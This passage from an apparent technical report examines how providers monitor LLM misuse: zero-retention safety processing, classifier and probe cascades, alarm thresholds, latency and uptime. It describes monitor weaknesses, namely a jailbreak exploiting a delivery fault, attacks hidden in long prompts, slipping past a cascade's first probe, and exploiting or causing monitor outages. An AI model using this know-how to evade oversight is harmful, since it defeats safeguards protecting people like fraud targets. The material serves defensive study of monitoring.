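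The rule put off some customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

Both companies have since designed systems that leave stored content with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across related exchanges. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. If a hospital ran Ruth's chat service, it could read the flagged conversation, and OpenAI would see something like "poisoning, low". The hospital could then share the text to show that the alert was wrong.

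According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so Ruth wouldn't get this protection on her own account.

Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

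In both systems, the provider's software still has to read the content to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that keeping text from employees is different from keeping it from the company's systems. Unless customers can inspect the software or rely on attestation, they have to trust that it sends out only what the provider promises.

### Data-protection law

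The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives providers a reason to keep content inside the serving environment, though it does not forbid outside monitors. Under its minimisation rule, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If a verdict is enough to decide whether to suspend an account, the provider will struggle to justify sending the whole conversation outside. The law also limits how long organisations may keep personal data and sets stricter conditions for health information, such as Ruth's HIV status.

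The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital offers Ruth a chat service, the hospital is normally the controller and the LLM provider its processor. The provider then needs the hospital's authorisation before it passes her data to an outside monitoring company, and the monitoring company has to accept the same data-protection duties by contract. Anthropic's customers complained that each new data vendor meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts.

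Sending activations instead of text may not avoid these duties. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the law should treat activations like the prompts they encode, since an attacker can recover the exact words. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's parameters are not personal data. The commissioner was considering traces of training data in the parameters, whereas activations come from what a user has just typed. The case for treating activations like prompts is strongest when the recipient gets full activations and can decode them and link them to a person, and much weaker when it gets a single score without an account ID.

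### Shared administrators and partial views

Critics reply that a monitor beside the model shares the model's weaknesses. The same administrators can usually change or switch off both, and a single intruder, software fault or power failure may disable both. If only the monitor's verdicts leave the serving environment, outsiders may not notice that it has been disabled, because it can look the same as a monitor that has found nothing to flag.

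Content can also leak without leaving the environment. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, examined software that runs models on people's own computers. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had finished with them and found that some applications stored conversations as plain text. In llama.cpp, a widely used serving engine, one logged-in user was able to restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials. Commercial services run different software and may be better protected, but they also have to erase memory and keep users separate.

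Keeping human reviewers away from the content may also make abuse detection less accurate, as Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review. If the customer is honest, its own staff can make up for this. But if a company was set up to commit fraud, alerts sent only to the customer would reach only the people committing it. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting zero retention to eligible customers and running its real-time classifiers on all traffic. OpenAI reduces it by receiving the category and severity of each alert.

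Even a perfect internal monitor covers only one provider's traffic. Someone could ask one company's model for a sample payroll notice and another's for a login page, and neither provider would see the whole fraud. An outside monitor that received text from both could connect the two requests, but it would also hold the private conversations of both companies' users. Providers could instead exchange verdicts about accounts they had already flagged. That would expose much less, but it would miss a user whose requests to each provider looked harmless.

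## How much misuse each kind of forwarded material reveals

Keeping the user's request from the monitor can hide misuse as well as private details. Suppose the person targeting Dana Okafor asks the model how to sign the fake email, and the model answers, "Payroll Team, extension 4410. Send it the morning before payday." This answer looks harmless on its own, but a monitor that also receives the request can recognise the fraud.

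### The output alone and with its conversation

Anthropic has tested both arrangements against people it paid to defeat them. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each subject, and further steps translated and reworded them.

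Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten target questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success, but it exploited a delivery fault that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. An operator therefore has to test the relay as well as the monitor.

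That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results are weaker evidence about the later version.

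In the January 2026 successor, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first and then checks each new batch of output tokens together with everything before it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, further testing of the older design had found harmful outputs that made sense only alongside the prompt.

Testers then attacked both designs. Anthropic counted a high-risk finding when one attack drew harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions. The older design had 13 such findings in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate. Luck could explain the difference, because if the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 findings about a quarter of the time. The refusal rates are better evidence that context helps. The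 exchange classifier refused 0.038% of live traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design. Reading the context took 50% more computation.

Determined users still got some exchanges past every system that Anthropic tested, but the workarounds tend to make the model's answers worse. On a hard science test, one workaround cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

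### Selected quotations and the moment of harm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Oxford, measures whether a monitor catches misuse and whether it does so in time. Counts of successful attacks measure only the first. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and in many of them a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent individually.

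Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back and, at message 68, mails the stolen data to the attacker. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor's timing counts as correct only if its first flag falls inside the window. This definition suits agents that act for the user. In an ordinary chat, the user could copy the draft at message 14 and send it himself, so a flag at message 25 would come too late.

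The researchers gave the same language model, Gemma 4 26B, different parts of the transcript to read. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The results for split-up requests were:

| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
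| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Adding the conversation raised recall by about 16 percentage points. The monitor that read quotations did nearly as well as those that read everything, and had the best timing of the four. One call to the model picks out passages and another scores them. A provider could run the selection inside the serving environment and send only the quotations to an outside monitor. But the selecting model has to read the whole conversation and could quote any part of it. The benchmark did not include excerpts with personal details removed, so the result doesn't show whether a monitor could still tell Ruth from a poisoner after redaction.

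How well the monitor detects misuse also depends on what it is asked to judge. The benchmark includes prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions that the agent follows. When the monitor judged overall intent, its AUC on these attacks was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When it read the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.985.

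Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag can still prevent harm if the user has bad intentions, so a provider concerned with misuse might value it more highly than the benchmark scores it. The drawback is that similar preparation also occurs in honest work.

Monitors also flagged transcripts in which the agent did no harm. The researchers copied harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. Blocking a refusal protects nobody, although someone who reviews accounts would want to know about the request.

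These figures are probably higher than a live service would achieve. A monitor that flagged 10% of harmless exchanges would raise about 100,000 false alarms for every million of them. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test data, and fixing them in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. One language model wrote all the completed transcripts, and none of the main tests involved a user trying to evade the monitor.

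### What activations add to the text

A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the exact text and the model can compute them again. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence as

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

Here *Y* is what the monitor predicts, such as whether the exchange is harmful, *A* is the activations, and *O* is everything the model read. The formula means someone who already knows *O* learns nothing more about *Y* from *A*. Any rule that works on activations could in principle work on text, by computing the activations from it first.

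Real text monitors fall short of this ideal, but adding activations can make up some of the difference. In one of Gao's tests, a classifier based on word patterns caught 37.8% of high-stakes requests at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. Adding activations raised this to 64.2%. In another test, the text monitor used a 14-billion-parameter language model to help predict whether a smaller model would refuse a request, and adding activations raised its recall from 61.3% to 71.9%.

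A monitor might also learn more from the computations that produced an answer than from a later rereading of the same words. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this with stories from an online forum. The model had to decide whether the storyteller was in the wrong, and the user hinted at a preferred answer. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer, which isn't directly visible in the transcript.

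Their monitor was a small set of extra weights, attached to the model and switched on only after the conversation ended. It could draw on everything the model had stored while reading and answering. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version on the original computations and others on computations from altered transcripts. Across four models, the AUC scores were:

| What the monitor was trained and tested on | AUC |
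|---|---|
| The original computations | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words, packed into a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same conversation, with an added system instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |

The original computations always beat the strongest alternative, but never by more than 0.014. They helped more when paraphrasing the story changed the model's behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues studied hints and prompt injection, not misuse. The advantage may well be smaller for misuse, because a request for a phishing email is easier to see in the text than the influence of a hint.

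This means an outside monitor with the exact text and a copy of the model would lose little by not receiving activations. Oldfield's team replayed the transcripts through the model instead of saving the live computations, and the results were nearly identical. But replaying requires running the whole model again, which a probe avoids. For detecting misuse, the main benefit of activations is therefore that monitoring takes less compute. Access to hidden information is a smaller and less certain benefit.

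Hidden information matters more when the model itself might misbehave. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

One response is to translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but as of December 2026 it did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes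 many techniques in the wider field as still new, with poorly understood limits.

### Combining a probe with a text monitor

Since probes are cheap and text monitors often judge difficult cases better, several companies combine them in a cascade. The average cost per exchange is then

cost of the first check + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the second check

In Anthropic's production design, a linear probe reads every exchange while the model writes. It passes on the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score uses both:

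final score = 0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × classifier's raw score

If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the final score is 0.65, so strong evidence of misuse from the probe can outweigh weak evidence against it from the classifier. Averaging works well because the two make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched the text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other.

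*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this design with the earlier ones:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | High-risk findings per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

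The older design's refusal rate is lower than the 0.38 points reported in 2025 because Anthropic rebuilt the system for this comparison. Part of the saving comes from newer, more efficient classifiers rather than the cascade itself. The last row's refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused. Its red-team result rests on a single finding in 198,000 attempts and about 1,700 hours, so the ranking by findings is uncertain, but the drop in computation is far too large to be chance.

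Anthropic's experiments also suggest that such a probe should run inside the serving environment. The probe did best when it read every layer of the model. One layer's activations would nearly fill a fast network link, so a relay could not forward every layer's activations.

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* examines users' prompts but not the model's answers. Simple probes failed on long prompts because they averaged their scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage had little effect on the result. One probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The team's preferred design computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the same attacks, despite being trained only on short prompts.

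The researchers compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that received written instructions for the task:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
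| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, while the language model monitor did better on attacks that unfolded gradually or were disguised in a new way.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and the language model classifies the rest. One setting had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in live versions of Gemini.

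Both cascades share a weakness that Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The second monitor, which uses more compute, never receives a case that the probe clears. An attacker therefore only has to get past the probe, however good the second monitor is.

Claude can also make the first check itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each response for Claude to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model's computations for the conversation are still in memory. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. A relay could forward this assessment instead of the conversation, though the explanation might reveal something about the user.

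At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. A jailbreak that gets the model to help might also cause it to rate the conversation as safe.

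### Setting the alarm threshold

An operator has to choose the threshold score at which the monitor raises an alarm. A high AUC can be misleading because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic.

In an extreme example from Gao's study, a probe had an AUC of 0.92 at predicting whether an agent would obey a hidden instruction but, at a threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The test set was slightly smaller than planned, but the result shows that a probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds a live service needs.

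The more times a monitor checks a conversation, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, ten independent checks of a harmless conversation give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who measures the false-positive rate per check but stops the whole conversation after any alarm will interrupt many more users than expected.

The operator also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below a limit α, the number of examples must be at least

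ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 examples for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The examples must be independent, so a thousand chunks from one conversation don't count as a thousand examples. They must also resemble the traffic the monitor will face. In Gao's tests of agents, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced false-alarm rates of 19–20% on new tasks.

### A million exchanges

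A cascade can remove many of the false alarms that arise when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a monitor has 93% recall and a 0.56% false-positive rate. These rates are close to two of the Iris Cyber Probe's results, though those came from separate tests. A second monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then reads whatever the first one flags:

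| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 93 | about 5,600 | 1.6% |
| Flagged by both | about 84 | about 56 | 60% |

The second monitor has to read fewer than 6,000 exchanges, so it can be large and slow. It removes 99% of the false alarms but misses nine of the 93 harmful exchanges. A team of human reviewers could reasonably examine the remaining 140 exchanges.

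This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, so the second is as accurate on exchanges the first one flagged as on ordinary traffic. That is unlikely for harmless exchanges, because the flagged ones are unusually hard to judge. Ruth's question about a dangerous dose could easily mislead both monitors for the same reason.

According to Google's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions. If the second monitor also wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless exchanges it received, about 790 false alarms would remain instead of 56, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

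Shared mistakes, by contrast, improve recall. If both monitors tend to miss the same harmful exchanges, the second misses fewer of those the first has caught, and the cascade could catch up to 90 of the 100 instead of 84. A provider can check its own cascade by having people label a sample of the exchanges the first monitor flags and measuring the second monitor on those. To estimate how many harmful exchanges the first monitor misses, the provider also has to label a sample of the traffic that monitor clears.

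## What waiting for the monitor costs in delay and hardware

How long a user waits depends on the monitor's speed and on how much text the relay collects before each check. Four numbers determine the delay:

- *N*, the length of the answer in tokens
- *v*, the number of tokens the model writes per second
- *c*, the number of tokens in a chunk
- *d*, the round trip, or the time between sending text to the monitor and receiving its verdict

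Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and each check by the monitor takes 0.2 seconds. Without a monitor, the user sees the first token almost immediately and the last after 12 seconds, ignoring the time the model takes to process the prompt.

### Three ways to wait

A relay that holds the whole answer releases it after *N* ÷ *v* + *d*, or 12.2 seconds, while one that holds chunks of 50 tokens releases the first chunk after *c* ÷ *v* + *d*, or 1.2 seconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, each check except the last overlaps with the writing of the next chunk, so the last token is 0.2 seconds late. If the model pauses for each of the 12 checks, the pauses add up to 2.4 seconds.

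| Method | First text arrives | Last text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.02 s | 12.0 s |
| Hold the whole answer | 12.2 s | 12.2 s |
| Check chunks while the model keeps writing | 1.2 s | 12.2 s |
| Pause the model for each check | 1.2 s | 14.4 s |

A person reading along would much prefer to get the answer in chunks than to look at a blank screen for 12 seconds, but chunks don't help a program that needs the complete answer before it can act.

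Smaller chunks show the first text sooner, but only down to a limit. The monitor has to finish each chunk before the next is ready, so a chunk needs at least *v* × *d* tokens, which is 10 in this case. The first text then arrives after 0.4 seconds. Below that limit, a monitor that handles one check at a time falls further behind with every chunk, and the last text is late by

*d* + (*N* ÷ *c* − 1) × (*d* − *c* ÷ *v*)

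With 5-token chunks, this comes to 12.1 seconds, which doubles the time to the complete answer. The relay can avoid the backlog by sending all the text accumulated since the last check, or the operator can pay for several checks to run at once.

*SentGuard* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 160-token answers, split into 16 chunks, and a guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, and pausing for every chunk added 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model produced chunks faster than the guard could check them, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation used the guard's average time for every check, so it leaves out the effect of unusually slow checks.

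Smaller chunks also increase the monitor's work if it rereads the answer from the start at every check. For a 600-token answer, it processes a total of 3,900 tokens with 50-token chunks and 18,300 with 10-token chunks. A monitor that keeps its earlier computations in memory avoids most of this work.

### What makes up the round trip

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds up the total time for a service that checks both the request and the answer:

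total = request check + model + answer check + 2 × network delay

Reported times for different guard models range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before, but a check on the request can run while the model writes. In the *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tests, no guard added delay, because each decided before the model finished a 200-token answer.

Distance sets a minimum for the network delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between Virginia and Frankfurt, roughly 6,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 65 milliseconds. A relay that checks chunks while the model keeps writing adds this delay to the answer only once, whereas pausing for 12 checks adds about 0.8 seconds in total.

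Uber built a monitor that holds requests to its customer-facing agents, and the agents' answers, until it has checked them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet this target because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open model on its own hardware. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In the tests used to choose a model, its median check took 95 milliseconds, compared with 170 for an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters.

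Uber sped up the checks further by having the monitor answer with a single token, allow or block. About 93% of the monitor's input is instructions that stay the same across requests, so the server can reuse its earlier computation on that part. If a monitor also explains its verdicts, the user doesn't have to wait for the explanation. *Protect* (2025) describes a gateway that acts on the verdict as soon as it arrives and logs the explanation later.

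### Why averages mislead

If 99 checks take 0.1 seconds each and one takes 10 seconds, the average is about 0.2 seconds. Engineers therefore also report percentiles such as P99, the time within which 99% of checks finish. When Uber raised the load on one accelerator from 5 to 50 checks per second, the median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, but the P99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds. These times exclude network delay. Uber keeps them low partly by rejecting inputs above a length limit, which make up about 2% of production traffic. A misuse monitor could not safely skip long inputs, since attackers can hide requests in them.

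Slow checks affect more answers than the 1% suggests, because an answer can need many checks. The chance that at least one of *n* independent checks is among the slowest 1% is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This gives 11% for an answer with 12 checks and 63% for an agent that needs 100 checks to finish a task.

Many checks are slow because they wait in a queue. In the simplest queueing model, a check's average time, including the wait, is the time it needs on an idle machine divided by the share of time the machine is idle. A 20-millisecond check takes 40 milliseconds on average when the machine is busy half the time, and 200 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time. Keeping delays short therefore means paying for hardware that is often idle.

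A timeout limits the wait but leaves the relay without a verdict. If 1% of checks time out, about 11% of the 12-check answers will either contain an unchecked chunk or stop partway, depending on whether the relay fails open or closed.

Pausing adds even more delay inside the serving engine, where one user's wait can stall everyone else in the batch. According to *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, such stalls can take far more time than the monitor's own computation. Suppose that 64 users share a batch and each answer needs 12 pauses of 0.2 seconds. If every pause stops the whole batch and no two coincide, the pauses add 154 seconds to the 12 seconds spent generating text. Checking all 64 users at once would cut the added time to 2.4 seconds, but each pause would then last as long as the slowest of the 64 checks.

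A relay outside the engine avoids the stall, but the model keeps generating text while the monitor checks it. If the answer is harmful, the model generates about 10 unwanted tokens before it stops, which takes a trivial amount of computation.

### When the monitor is down

A service that fails closed works only when both the model and the monitor work. If their failures are independent, the availability of the service is the product of the two:

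| Model available | Monitor available | Service available | Time down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Not required | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98.9% | 96 hours |

Failing open, which means sending output unchecked whenever the monitor is down, keeps the service available 99.9% of the time. If the monitor is also available 99.9% of the time, about 1,000 of every million exchanges go unchecked. If 200 of the million are harmful and arrive at random times, usually none of them are among those 1,000.

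However, people who misuse a model can watch for an outage and send as many requests as possible before it ends. They may also be able to cause an outage by flooding the monitor with long inputs. At one request every five seconds, a person could get more than 6,000 unchecked answers during an 8.8-hour outage.

A spare monitor reduces both problems. If two monitors are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, at least one will be available 99.99% of the time. But a faulty update or a broken network link can disable both at once. Uber sends each check only to a working machine in the same region, so losing one machine reduces capacity without stopping the others.

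A cascade also limits how much traffic an outage blocks. If Anthropic's cascade blocked only the exchanges that needed its second classifier while that classifier was down, the outage would stop 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it.

### A second model or a reading of the first

The hardware a monitor needs depends on how often it runs. If 1,000 answers are streaming at once at 50 tokens per second, checking every 50 tokens requires 1,000 checks per second. At the highest load Uber tested, this would take 20 accelerators. Checking each answer once at the end requires about 83 checks per second, which would take two accelerators. Both accelerator counts are rough, because Uber's monitor judges whether a message fits an agent's job, and a check for misuse might take longer.

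A same-pass monitor, such as a probe on the main model's activations, needs much less hardware. *AERIC* (2026) compares a monitor of this kind with separate guard models. The main model, Qwen3-8B, answered 63 harmful requests with up to 64 tokens each on a single GPU. AERIC and Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate streaming guard, checked every new token. Two larger guards reread the exchange every eight tokens. The model kept writing even after a monitor raised an alarm, so the times reflect only the cost of monitoring:

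| Monitor | Average time per answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,163 ms | – |
| AERIC | 1,191 ms | 2.34% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 2,088 ms | 79.40% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 3,026 ms | 158.73% |
| WildGuard | 3,685 ms | 216.74% |

The comparison overstates how long users would wait for a guard running on its own hardware. If the answers ran to the full 64 tokens, Qwen3Guard took about 14 milliseconds per token, while the main model took 18. On a second GPU, the guard could therefore have kept pace with the main model and added little delay beyond the final check, so the operator's main cost would be that GPU.

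AERIC was also slightly better than Qwen3Guard at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones in DiaSafety, a set of conversations where the harm depends on context. Its AUC was 0.71, against 0.68. Both scores are too low to justify blocking answers automatically.

Tests on larger models also suggest that same-pass monitoring adds little delay. Alibaba's PGuard, running inside SGLang with models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, added at most 3.56% to the time to first token and 3.07% to the time for each later token. Using a separate large guard model instead raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original. In the HE-Guardrail tests, a separate Llama Guard occupied a second GPU and about 140 gigabytes of memory, while a method that reads the main model's activations needed about 5 gigabytes.

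A small delay on every token can add up. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a same-pass monitor adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-8B with one user at a time. Over 600 tokens, that delays the last token by about 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the separate check that runs while the model writes.

### Moving activations without stopping the model

An operator who wants to read activations outside the inference engine first has to copy them off the GPU. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a simple approach, a vLLM plug-in that pauses the model while copying activations to main memory. Even at one request per second, the median time to first token was 152–252 milliseconds with the plug-in, compared with 12–34 milliseconds without it.

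Their own system, DMI-Lib, lets the model continue during the transfer. Like Goodfire's system, it first copies activations to a reserved area of the GPU's memory and moves them to main memory afterwards, but it also works while the model writes. The reserved area is a ring buffer, so writing returns to the start of the area when it reaches the end. The operator places hooks in the model where DMI-Lib should copy activations. After each copy, the GPU writes a short record of the data's location and length where the main processor can check it with little overhead. A thread on the main processor checks for these records and collects the data in batches.

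Serving engines often record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it to save time. Ordinary Python hooks interrupt the replay, but DMI-Lib's copying step is part of the recorded sequence. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ring buffer with Python hooks, the overhead of generating a token rose from 5% to 64%.

The limit is the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to main memory. If the hooks produce data faster than the link can carry it, the buffer fills up, and the operator faces the same choice as with an overfull probe queue. DMI-Lib can drop the activations of selected requests. The model still answers those requests normally, but their activations go unmonitored. In a deliberately extreme test with 325 hooks, dropping some requests' activations cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

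Ordinary workloads stayed far below that limit. Yu and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on an H100 GPU. In offline tests on stored requests, with seven hooks in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time, compared with 34–60% for standard PyTorch hooks. In online tests with vLLM, where requests arrived at random times, DMI-Lib's average overhead was about 6% at moderate load.

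These figures cover collecting the activations but not sending them to another machine or running a probe on them. The online results are also medians, so they don't show how slow the slowest requests were. But the tests collected far more data than many monitors need. The Iris Cyber Probe, for example, reads a single layer. Setting aside 2 gigabytes of GPU memory for the buffer reduced the largest batch that fit on the GPU from 124 requests to 116.

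### How long each use can wait

In a chat, the delay before the first text matters most. A wait of 1.2 seconds is noticeable but probably acceptable, and a smaller first chunk would shorten it. The reader is unlikely to notice a later check of 0.2 seconds, or even a full second, because the model writes much faster than most people read. Holding a long answer for 12 seconds is harder to justify, except on the most dangerous subjects.

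A voice service has less time than a chat service to check its first words, because people expect a spoken reply within a fraction of a second. Chunks of 50 tokens would be too slow. With 10-token chunks, the first words clear the monitor after 0.4 seconds, and converting them to speech adds to the delay. Later chunks can be checked with less time pressure than in chat, because ten tokens take roughly three seconds to speak. The relay can check the next words while the user listens and drop any that fail. A voice service therefore needs a fast monitor for its first chunk but could use a slower one afterwards.

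For a coding agent, total time matters more than the time to the first token. A task with 100 steps of 12 seconds each takes 20 minutes. Holding every step for 0.2 seconds adds 20 seconds, which few users would mind, but a large monitor that takes 3 seconds per step adds 5 minutes. The operator could avoid most of that delay by holding only steps with outside effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and monitoring a copy of the rest while the agent continues. If the monitor is down, the agent can usually wait and retry, so failing closed delays the task but need not ruin it.

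Batch jobs, such as summarising 10,000 documents overnight, tolerate the longest delays. Nobody is reading the answers as they are generated, so the relay can hold each one until a large monitor has checked all of it. If the monitor fails, the relay can keep holding answers until it recovers, because an hour's outage only makes the results an hour late. The operator can also run the checks when the hardware would otherwise be idle, so thorough monitoring costs least for these jobs.

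## Whether anyone can check that the relay runs as promised

The detection rates and delays in the earlier sections assume that the monitor reads every answer and that the relay acts on its verdicts. A client usually can't confirm either. A harmless answer looks the same whether or not a monitor checked it. A provider could also make its service faster and cheaper to run by quietly switching off an expensive monitor. Dana Okafor, who would receive the phishing email, isn't a customer of the service and has even less chance of finding out.

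### Who runs the monitor

| Who runs it | What it can see | What it can stop | What it could abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text, activations and account history on its own service | Answers, accounts, features or the whole model | It could weaken the monitor to save money, or reuse the conversations |
| Customer, such as a hospital | Conversations in its own application, but rarely activations | Its own users and their tool calls | It could ignore alerts, or spy on its staff and patients |
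| Cloud host | Anything on its machines that protected hardware does not seal off | The machines and the network connection | It could copy text, or vouch for software that isn't running |
| Independent auditor | Whatever records and samples the provider shares | Usually nothing directly, though it can publish its findings | It could leak what it sees, or go easy on a paying client |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | With the right powers, an entire service | It could turn a misuse monitor into a surveillance system |

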